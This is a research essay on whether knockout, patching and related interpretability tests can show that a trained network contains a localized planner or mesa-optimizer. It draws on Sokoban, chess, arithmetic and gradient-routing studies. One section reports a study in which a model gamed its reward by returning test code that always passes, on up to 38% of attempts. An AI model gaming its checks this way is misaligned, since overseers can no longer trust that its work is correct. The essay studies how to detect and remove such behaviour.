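*Clarifying mesa-optimization* gives the example of a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster doesn't search in that second, but relies on heuristics that were shaped by earlier searches and approximate the result of a search. With more time, the grandmaster does search, but ignores most branches and may already know the best play for the next five rounds in a familiar position. Better players skip more steps, and there is no obvious point at which skipping steps turns a search into a set of heuristics.

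*Searching for Searching for Search* tries to distinguish search from heuristics and does not succeed. It starts by separating selection, which generates and evaluates many options, from control, which follows a rule without comparing options, as a thermostat does. But we could also describe a thermostat as searching over "up" and "down", and a network with a fixed number of layers can only approximate a long search with heuristics. The essay then defines search broadly enough to cover every kind, as a process that generates options for actions, outcomes or intermediate points, updates them repeatedly, and ends with one action. It calls this definition useless because it is too broad to help anyone find search in a network.

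The first premise is therefore weaker than it looks. This is equally a problem for anyone who claims to have located a search by knockout and for a critic who says that a network has "only" heuristics.

### Predictions about trained networks

Hobbhahn and Peigné made several predictions in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that could show their view to be wrong. The game-playing results bear on them unevenly:

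- Small networks won't learn the standard solutions to optimization tasks such as the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit). Nobody in the game studies tested this task, but the Sokoban network does apply the same route-extending step repeatedly, which is the kind of procedure they did not expect.
- The same will be true of networks that solve mazes. The cheese-seeking network's sensitivity to straight-line distance fits this prediction, while the recurrent network that fills in dead ends counts against it.
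- It will also be true of networks that play chess. Leela uses different heads for different patterns of squares, as a stack of heuristics might, but it also seems to reuse machinery for near and distant moves.
- A general-purpose model such as GPT-3 won't call an internal optimizer when it plays chess. Leela was built for chess alone, so its look-ahead is not a test of this.
- Such a model will use different circuits for chess and Go, although one search algorithm could play both. Studies of networks that play a single game can't test this either.

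The results against the first two predictions come from recurrent networks, which Hobbhahn and Peigné had treated as a possible exception. A knapsack experiment on a network without recurrence would be more informative. One reader expected such a network to learn dynamic programming, the standard method, if it had more layers than the value of the largest weight in the problem. Dynamic programming builds up the answer from the best solutions to smaller versions of the problem. The author replied that finding this method in the network would change their view of mesa-optimization quite a bit.

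The same comments contain an example of the third premise. A reader cited a 2022 experiment by Garg and colleagues, in which a 12-layer transformer learning from examples in its prompt closely matched the performance of a small network trained with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. The reader took this as evidence that transformers implement something close to gradient descent. But twelve layers can't run 5,000 ordinary steps in sequence, so the transformer must reach similar results in some other way.

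### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a collection of heuristics that does well on the usual knockout tests. They studied how the language model Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network then produce the answer there.

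To test whether this circuit was sufficient, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages over many arithmetic prompts. In the notation for knockouts, they measured

faithfulness = (v(S) − v(∅)) / (v(N) − v(∅))

where v is the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It still scored well when they kept only 200 neurons in each of the 16 later feed-forward layers, or about 1.5% of each layer.

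Nikankin and colleagues also plotted how strongly each neuron responds to every pair of numbers. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain range. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but many of them each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer. A researcher who had seen only the earlier results might have reported that the model has a compact arithmetic module.

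They then used two knockouts to check this account:

- They set all the neurons for one type of rule to zero. Accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts.
- For each prompt, they removed neurons whose rules should apply to it. This did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons with other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, another model they tested, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

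We would expect the first result if the rules overlap, since the other types still support the right answer when one type is missing. The model's mistakes also fit this account. Prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than prompts it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support.

These experiments are good evidence that a small, nearly sufficient set of neurons can contain many heuristics instead of a single procedure. They don't settle whether the computation feeding those neurons is also made of heuristics. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 must receive inputs that already reflect the approximate answer, so earlier parts of the network have done some of the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the types of rule, and counted a neuron as matching a rule if the overlap between the prompts that activated it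 most strongly and the rule's prompts exceeded 0.6. Arithmetic needs no search, so the study shows what heuristics can do on knockout tests but doesn't show how Leela works.

About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation. This loosely fits the prediction about chess and Go, since the model uses partly different neurons for related tasks.

### Counting explanations of a small network

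In the arithmetic study, evidence from individual neurons favoured one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests always lead to a single explanation. They call this property identifiability, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values.

They trained networks so small that they could check the possibilities exhaustively. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, for example:

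- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

To investigate which method a network uses, researchers can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, or they can propose an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its steps.

Méloux and colleagues started by looking for circuits in one tiny network and found 85 that each compute XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations, or ways to label its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. This gave 45,543 explanations of the network.

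Méloux and colleagues also started from candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network using interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. Suppose that an algorithm first computes "A or B". The researcher runs the algorithm on one input, replaces this intermediate value with its value on another input, and records the output. They then make the corresponding swap in the network's neurons. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the two outputs agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and both reached 100% accuracy, in a combined 159 different placements in the network.

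Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

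These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. A perfect circuit here only has to be sufficient, not necessary or as small as possible, so some of the 85 may be the same circuit with a harmless extra connection. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that would also require a causal reason for leaving components out. They also count one algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although the network could just contain copies of it. But the two algorithms that both fitted perfectly are harder to dismiss.

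### Fitting any algorithm to any network

With larger networks, researchers rarely expect each step of an algorithm to have its own neurons. They look for a mapping that translates the activations of a layer into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. To intervene, they translate the activations, swap the relevant numbers and translate back:

new activations = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(old activations)))

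Here φ is the mapping and φ⁻¹ reverses it. Most studies allow only linear mappings, which amount to rotating the axes along which they measure the activations. But the usual theory doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without the restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, given these conditions:

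- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- Some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

The proof shows that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it. Roughly, if every input leaves its own pattern in a layer, a complicated enough mapping can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the pattern and then make each swap produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. Because the fit comes from the mapping, it is almost no evidence of how the network computes.

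Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings for the task of completing "Mary and John" sentences with the right name, using an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. Their most flexible mappings fitted this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. Even with a flexible mapping, the fit of one proposed algorithm for another task stayed at about 50%, probably because the mapping was still too small.

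In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear mappings fitted the likely algorithms much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested where the network holds the intermediate results. More flexible, non-linear mappings removed this evidence because they fitted nearly perfectly in every layer. A claim that a planner's variables are in one layer can therefore depend on which mappings the researcher allowed.

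### Narrowing the choice

The simplest reply is to restrict the mapping, which excludes lookup tables and makes differences between layers visible again. However, the restriction assumes something about how networks store information that the experiment can't test. A linear mapping, for example, would miss a plan stored in another form. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the mapping as part of the explanation under test, which at least makes the assumption explicit. Restriction helps less with the XOR results, because those mappings were already simple ranges of activation.

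Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation's fit to a network is well defined. But two explanations can fit equally well, and a perfect fit can be worthless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, for example, that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself.

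Researchers can also require an explanation to work in new situations. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on some names and tested it on others, the fit was poor, so this requirement can expose a mapping that has memorized its examples. It can also help distinguish search from heuristics. In AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined a position with two routes to checkmate, one by knight and one by rook. If a researcher blocked the network's representation of the knight's later move, a planner should switch to the rook. Jenner replied that there was not much evidence on this.

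But generalization is also a matter of degree. A broad enough set of heuristics might pass a test on new positions, and a real search might fail it because it scores those positions poorly. XOR has only four basic inputs, so new inputs can hardly distinguish between explanations that already agree on all four.

Examining the weights gives more direct evidence that a network executes a search algorithm, because it can show how one step produces the next. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues match the Sokoban network's channels and kernels to parts of a standard planner, including a model of how moves change the situation. There is no particular reason to expect unrelated heuristics to fit together this way. The analysis took a great deal of work, even though the network has only 1.28 million weights, about a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small.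 Examining the weights also doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in their networks and still found thousands of explanations.

The last reply is to ask how much optimization a network does, and of what kind, instead of whether it is an optimizer. Hobbhahn and Peigné prefer this question because they care mainly about whether a model can make long-term plans with harmful consequences. *Searching for Searching for Search* suggests looking for smaller steps, such as generating, evaluating, comparing and eliminating options, which are easier to define than search as a whole. Even these steps can be ambiguous. For example, merging two options has the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other.

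Treating optimization as a matter of degree avoids an argument about where search begins, but it gives up the claim that a knockout could show a network to be a mesa-optimizer in the original sense. It also weakens one of the main reasons to look for search, which was researchers' hope that finding it would reveal the network's goal. A process built from heuristics for separate steps may not have one consistent objective.

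## Which experiments would tell a localized optimizer from a distributed one?

Many explanations can fit the same network, so knockouts and patching will not single out one algorithm, but they can rule out broad kinds of explanation. Suppose that a network solves Sokoban levels that seem to require planning, and a researcher has found a candidate group, a small set of components that matter more on these levels than most others do. At least four hypotheses could be true:

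- One module: the group does the planning, and nothing else in the network can.
- Two copies: the group can plan, but so can another group elsewhere.
- A distributed planner: many components plan jointly, and the group contains only those with the largest effects.
- Heuristics only: nothing generates and compares plans, and the group contains rules that happen to suit many hard levels.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts. "Keep only the group" means removing every other component that might plan, but keeping the components that read the level and produce the move.

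| Test | One module | Two copies | Distributed planner | Heuristics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock out components singly | Large losses, all inside the group | Little loss anywhere | Losses from many components | Small losses, each on certain kinds of level |
| Remove the group | Planning stops | Planning continues | Planning gets worse | Failure on levels those rules suit |
| Keep only the group | Planning continues | Planning continues | Planning stops | Success only on levels those rules suit |
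| Rewrite the plan inside the group | The network follows the new plan | The other copy may restore the old plan | The effect is partial | Later moves fit the new plan only in familiar patterns |
| Give extra thinking time | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps little |

Each pair of hypotheses therefore calls for different tests:

| Pair | Tests that separate it |
|---|---|
| One module or two copies | Single knockouts, removing the group |
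| One module or a distributed planner | Keeping only the group |
| Two copies or a distributed planner | Removing the group, keeping only the group |
| One module or heuristics | Keeping only the group, rewriting, extra time |
| Two copies or heuristics | Removing the group, keeping only the group, rewriting, extra time |
| A distributed planner or heuristics | Rewriting, extra time |

In real networks, some of these predictions could be harder to tell apart. A module with backup components would survive most single knockouts. A distributed planner whose components form a long chain would stop completely when the researcher removed the group, just as a module would, so the second table distinguishes those two hypotheses by what happens when the researcher keeps only the group.

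The last pair is the hardest to tell apart. Heuristics that refine a rough guess also benefit from extra time, and a large enough set of them could adjust to many rewritten plans. The extra-time test also applies only to networks that can use more time, such as recurrent ones.

Giving the network extra time is more informative when combined with a knockout. If the group is the only planner, the network should gain nothing from extra time once the group is removed. If it still gains, something else is probably planning, or at least refining a guess. The Sokoban network's gain is only about five percentage points, so this experiment needs many levels. With 1,000 levels in each of the four conditions and success rates near 80%, the standard error of the change in the gain would be about 2.5 points, so the experiment could detect only a complete loss of the gain.

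### Measuring planning instead of general damage

Most of these tests depend on knowing whether planning has stopped, and a lower score doesn't show this by itself. The simplest remedy is to compare levels that need planning with levels that don't:

| | Easy levels | Hard levels |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 95 | 90 |
| Candidate group removed | 85 | 40 |
| Drop | 10 | 50 |

If general damage accounts for about 10 points of the loss on both kinds of level, the remaining 50 − 10 = 40 points are specific to planning.

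That assumption may be wrong, because almost any damage might hurt hard levels more than easy ones. The researcher should therefore remove many other groups of the same size and calculate the same difference for each. Suppose these controls typically lower the scores to 85 and 75. Their difference is 15 − 10 = 5 points, so 35 of the 40 points are particular to the candidate group. But if the controls lower the scores to 85 and 45, their difference is 35, and only 5 points are particular to the candidate group.

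Removing groups of equal size may not do equal damage. Random components might contribute so little that removing them has no effect on any level, which would make the candidate group look specific to planning merely because it contributes something. A stricter control uses groups whose removal also lowers performance on easy levels by about 10 points. Taufeeque and colleagues matched the number of channels when they deleted the memory of path channels and of other channels in their Sokoban network, but they measured the damage on levels of one difficulty, so their figures don't separate a loss of planning from a general decline.

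The choice of scale also matters when scores are close to 100. If a knockout lowers the easy score from 99 to 97 and the hard score from 70 to 47, the planning-specific loss seems to be 23 − 2 = 21 points. In log odds, the easy score falls by 1.12 and the hard score by 0.97, so the apparent planning-specific loss disappears. In the example with drops of 10 and 50 points, the log odds fall by 1.21 and 2.60, so that result holds on either scale.

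Easy and hard levels should also differ as little as possible except in whether they require planning. Hard levels often have longer routes and more walls, and a knockout might affect how the network handles those. A researcher could build pairs of levels that are identical except for one wall, so that pushing the nearest box first works in the easy version but makes the hard version unsolvable. Outcome devaluation has a similar advantage, because the movement stays the same.

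### Sampling many knockouts

A researcher who has no candidate group yet, or who suspects there is a second one, has to remove components in combination. A large network has too many combinations to test them all, but a random sample can still be informative. Researchers developed this approach on evolved agents, simulated creatures whose neural networks improve by selection over many generations.

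Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, studied agents that had evolved to navigate and look for food. They knocked out random sets of neurons, measured how well each agent performed, and looked for numbers that would predict the results:

predicted performance = f(sum of the contributions of the intact neurons)

Here f can be any smooth curve that never falls as the sum rises. The method starts with arbitrary contributions and finds the best curve for them. It then finds the best contributions for that curve and repeats both steps until the predictions stop improving. The researchers disconnected motor neurons from the rest of the network instead of silencing them, so that the agent could still move.

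They summarized each agent's contributions in a localization index:

localization = standard deviation of the contributions / largest possible standard deviation

The index is 0 if every neuron contributes equally, which they compare to Lashley's equipotentiality, and 1 if a single neuron does everything. Three agents scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47. For comparison, in a network of ten neurons the index would be 0.51 if three neurons shared the work equally and 0.33 if five did. These agents were therefore between localized and distributed.

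In all three agents, a "command neuron" that switched the network between two very different kinds of behaviour made a large contribution. The motor neurons contributed almost nothing in the agent that could sense its position. They contributed much more in the other two, which used feedback from their movements as a form of memory. For each agent, predicted and measured performance had a correlation of at least 0.99 across 100 new sets of knockouts. But accurate predictions of performance don't explain what each neuron does. The command neuron chooses between behaviours, and other neurons may carry them out.

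A single curve also can't describe every network. Suppose planning has two steps, each with two interchangeable components: A or B does the first, and C or D does the second. A and C together can plan, but A and B together can't. By symmetry all four should have the same contribution, so the formula predicts the same performance for both pairs. No other choice of contributions fits every pair either.

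In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003), Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues extended the work on evolved agents to individual connections and found that multiple knockouts gave significantly better predictions than single ones. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues then replaced the fitted contributions with Shapley values in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). A component's Shapley value is the fall in the score when it is removed, averaged over every possible order of removing the components.

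This requires the score for every combination, or a good estimate of it, but not any particular curve. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (2005), Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues explain that the 2004 study applied the method to a model of how lampreys swim and to experiments that temporarily cooled parts of cats' brains. For their own study, they used published results from worms in which a laser had destroyed various pairs of sensory neurons. Only 31 of the 256 possible combinations were available, so they trained a statistical model on those to predict the others. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variation in held-out results, depending on which chemical the worms were moving towards.

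One pair of neurons, called ASE, contributed most for every chemical, while another, ASH, contributed negatively. To measure how the two pairs interact, the researchers compared ASE's contribution when ASH was intact and when it was destroyed. For three of the four chemicals, ASE contributed less when ASH was intact, which is a negative interaction. Copies of a planner also interact negatively, but a copy would not make the worm worse at finding the chemical, as ASH does. The sign of an interaction is therefore hard to interpret without the separate contributions.

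*Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) again applied the method to evolved agents, using versions that can handle networks of up to 100 elements. For a larger network, a researcher can sample removal orders at random. Removing Leela's 360 heads one at a time in 500 random orders takes 180,000 knockouts, far fewer than testing every set of four. But most of these knockouts leave the network badly damaged, and a head's average effect in a barely working network may be poor evidence of its role in planning. It would be sensible to stop each order after, say, the first 50 removals and look for interactions in the results.

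Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multiple knockouts in a small evolved network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. Cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut, but removing that neuron and all its connections did almost none. Multiple knockouts suggested that this was because another connection into the neuron had a harmful effect, which the connection to itself normally offset. If the researchers had removed only whole neurons, one at a time, they would have missed the most important neuron in the network.

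### Tests of sufficiency

Sampling can find a candidate group, but it doesn't show what the group can do alone. The most direct test is to keep only the group and replace the values of everything else. Its main weakness is that the replacement values may disrupt the group. Li and Janson suggest using the constants that do the least damage, and they prove that no other replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average over the task. If the network still can't plan with these constants, a poor choice of replacement is much less likely to be the reason, but the group may still need input from a removed component.

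Another approach is activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one level but replaces the group's output with its output from a second level, which differs only in the target's position. If the agent heads for the target's position in the second level, the group's output is enough to determine the plan. But the same thing would happen if the group only passed on a plan made elsewhere in the network.

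To find out whether the group computes the plan, the researcher can transplant its inputs. The researcher gives the group the inputs it would receive on the second level, lets it calculate its output, and passes only that output to the rest of the network, which is still working on the first level. Ma and Rui did something similar with Gemma's five heads. This changed the rhyme, but the heads may only have relayed it. The inputs must therefore not already contain the plan, which the researcher could check with classifiers and, more convincingly, by sending the second level's inputs directly to the later layers. If the agent changes its route only when the inputs pass through the group, the group is probably doing some of the planning.

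Causal scrubbing tests a more detailed explanation. The researcher writes down what each component is supposed to compute and which differences between inputs should not matter to it. Then they replace each component's activity with its activity on another input that differs only in those ways. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

Suppose the explanation is that the candidate group computes a box's route and later layers use only that route. The researcher would replace the group's output with its output on another level where the box takes the same route for different reasons, such as walls in different places. The researcher would also replace the activity of supposedly irrelevant components with their activity on random levels. If the agent still pushes the box along the route, the later layers need only the route from the group. To support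 a claim of search, the explanation would also have to describe how the group generates several routes, scores them and chooses one, and the researcher would scrub each step separately.

A vague explanation can pass this test too easily. In the extreme case, it treats no two levels as equivalent, so every component keeps its own activity and nothing changes. Passing is stronger evidence for an explanation that allows more replacements. Even then, a different algorithm that allows the same replacements would also pass.

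### Networks where the answer is known

Before relying on these tests, researchers can try them on networks whose organization they already know, the simplest of which are built by hand. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin designed one with ten neurons that included redundancy and feedback. Single knockouts missed three neurons that backed one another up. Measuring how closely each neuron's activity followed performance gave a high rating to a neuron that had no effect. The sampling method identified all the important neurons from 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

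Compilers such as Tracr translate a short program into a transformer's weights. A researcher could compile a route planner, compile it again with a spare copy of the planner included, and check whether the tests can tell the two networks apart. Compiled networks are usually much tidier than trained ones, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on trained ones, though success doesn't show that it will.

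Gradient routing trains a network so that the location of some of what it learns is known in advance. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) label some of the examples and block part of the update, so that those examples change only a chosen part of the network. The network still runs normally, since the method restricts only its learning.

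Their experiment closest to planning used an agent that moves around a 5 × 5 grid containing two marked squares, DIAMOND and GHOST. The agent has two modules and a gate that mixes their outputs. When the agent reached a square whose type the researchers could see, they used that experience to train only the matching module. After training, switching to the DIAMOND module steered the agent towards the diamond, even in situations where the square's type had been hidden during training. So training can put the pursuit of two goals in separate modules. However, the grid has no walls, so each module may contain only a simple rule for approaching its square.

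A larger experiment shows how a knockout can mislead even when the location is known. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words related to virology to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Removing those units increased the model's prediction error as follows:

| Text | After removal | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Related to bioweapons | +1.687 | +0.182 |
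| General | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Immediately after the knockout, the model's performance fell slightly more on general text than on the target text. A researcher who calculated a specific loss, as in the planning experiment, would have got 1.687 − 1.939 = −0.25 and concluded that the units had no special connection to virology. The difference appeared only after 32 steps of further training on general text, which repaired most of the general damage. The figure for the target text also includes a little retraining on virology, so the model had a chance to recover that knowledge too. General damage can therefore hide a real specialization, and brief retraining on easy levels might help reveal a planner, provided that the researcher checks that the retraining doesn't build a new one.

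Later methods avoid much of this damage by also training the rest of the network to work without the chosen part. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer for Spanish. Labelled Spanish stories changed only these reserved parts, which were switched off for a quarter of the English stories. Deleting the reserved parts after training removed most of the model's Spanish, even when a substantial share of the Spanish stories had no label. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

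They also measured how quickly a model relearns biology, to test whether any of that knowledge remained after removal. Once they had removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, it needed to train on 92 million words or pieces of words to return to normal. A model that had never seen the articles on biology and related subjects needed just as many, while one treated with a standard method for erasing knowledge needed only 13 million. Slow relearning suggests that the rest of the network doesn't contain a hidden copy. The same comparison could work for a planner if researchers had a similar network that had never learned to plan.

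Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, localized a form of cheating instead of knowledge. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on an arithmetic game that also required it to return the code that tests its answer. The model could earn full reward by returning a test that always passes. They added two sets of new units, called adapters, and let examples of detected cheating change only one of them. With both adapters in place, the model cheated in this way on up to 38% of attempts. Removing the adapter trained on detected cheating reduced cheating of every kind to almost zero. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the model without that adapter still did about 16 percentage points better than it had before training.

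Ward and colleagues also ran the model with only the cheating adapter, so they tested both removal and sufficiency. They report that by the end of training the cheating was entirely localized to the adapter. But both tests left the original model in place, which already cheated on 4.7% of attempts. The adapter seems to hold the tendency to cheat, and it may use abilities the original model already had.

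Their control is especially useful for calibrating a test. They trained another model with the same two adapters but let every example change both, and it still cheated on about 22% of attempts after they removed the same adapter. The two networks therefore have the same design, but the behaviour is localized in only one. A good test should distinguish them without access to the training records.

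### From prepared networks to ordinary ones

Success on these networks would show that a test can recognize a module, but not that ordinary training produces one. Cloud and colleagues suggest that it is very difficult to find the exact part of a normally trained network that performs a task, and they mention that networks can quickly relearn concepts that researchers have removed.

The tests will probably do worse on ordinary networks, for three reasons. The boundaries of a routed module are known in advance, while a researcher looking for a planner in an ordinary network has to find them. Networks like those of Shilov's and Ward's groups were also trained to work without the module, unlike ordinary networks, so removing it causes little general damage. Finally, the routed capabilities were mostly knowledge, a language or a tendency to cheat, and none of the experiments routed a search process.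 Planning may be harder to separate because it uses the same information about the level as every other part of play.

Moving a capability after ordinary training doesn't avoid the problem either. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for models built from many specialized blocks called experts. The method trains new hazardous knowledge into a few removable experts, and trains the others to work without them so that the hazardous knowledge already in the others decays. This may be useful for safety, but finding the knowledge in the removable experts afterwards wouldn't show where it was originally.

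A better calibration would use recurrent networks that play Sokoban. One team could train some networks with one routed planner, some with two, and some with no routing. Another team could then apply the tests without knowing which networks were which, giving an error rate for each test. Networks without routing might develop modules anyway, so the first team would also need to train some to spread out their planning, perhaps by switching off random groups of channels during training. The error rates would apply only to networks of similar size and design.

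### What would justify each claim

To claim that a candidate group is involved in planning, a researcher needs to show that knocking it out causes a larger planning-specific loss in performance than knocking out nearly any matched control group. The loss should appear with more than one kind of replacement value and on more than one scale of measurement. If knocking out each of 200 control groups lowers performance on easy levels as much as knocking out the candidate group does, but only one or two of them lower it as much on hard levels, the candidate group almost certainly matters to planning.

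Showing that a group of components carries out the optimization requires evidence of what happens inside the group. The plan should be absent from the group's inputs and present in its output, and giving the group another level's inputs should produce that level's plan. To show that the group searches, disabling one step of the search should also cause the specific failure expected from losing that step. Cutting the connections between competing routes in the Sokoban network came close to this standard, but only in one specially built level.

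Exclusivity requires the most experiments, because the researcher has to look for planning everywhere else. Keeping only the group should preserve planning on new levels. Removing it should reduce the network to the score that heuristics alone would earn, and extra thinking time should then make no difference. Sampled knockouts among the remaining components should reveal no backup, and the damaged network should relearn planning no faster than a similar network that never had it. The researcher should also show that the same search can detect a spare planner in comparable networks deliberately trained to have one. If the researcher finds the spare in 19 of 20 such networks, finding none in an ordinary network is fairly good evidence that the ordinary network has no spare of that kind, though it might still have one more diffuse than any that were planted.
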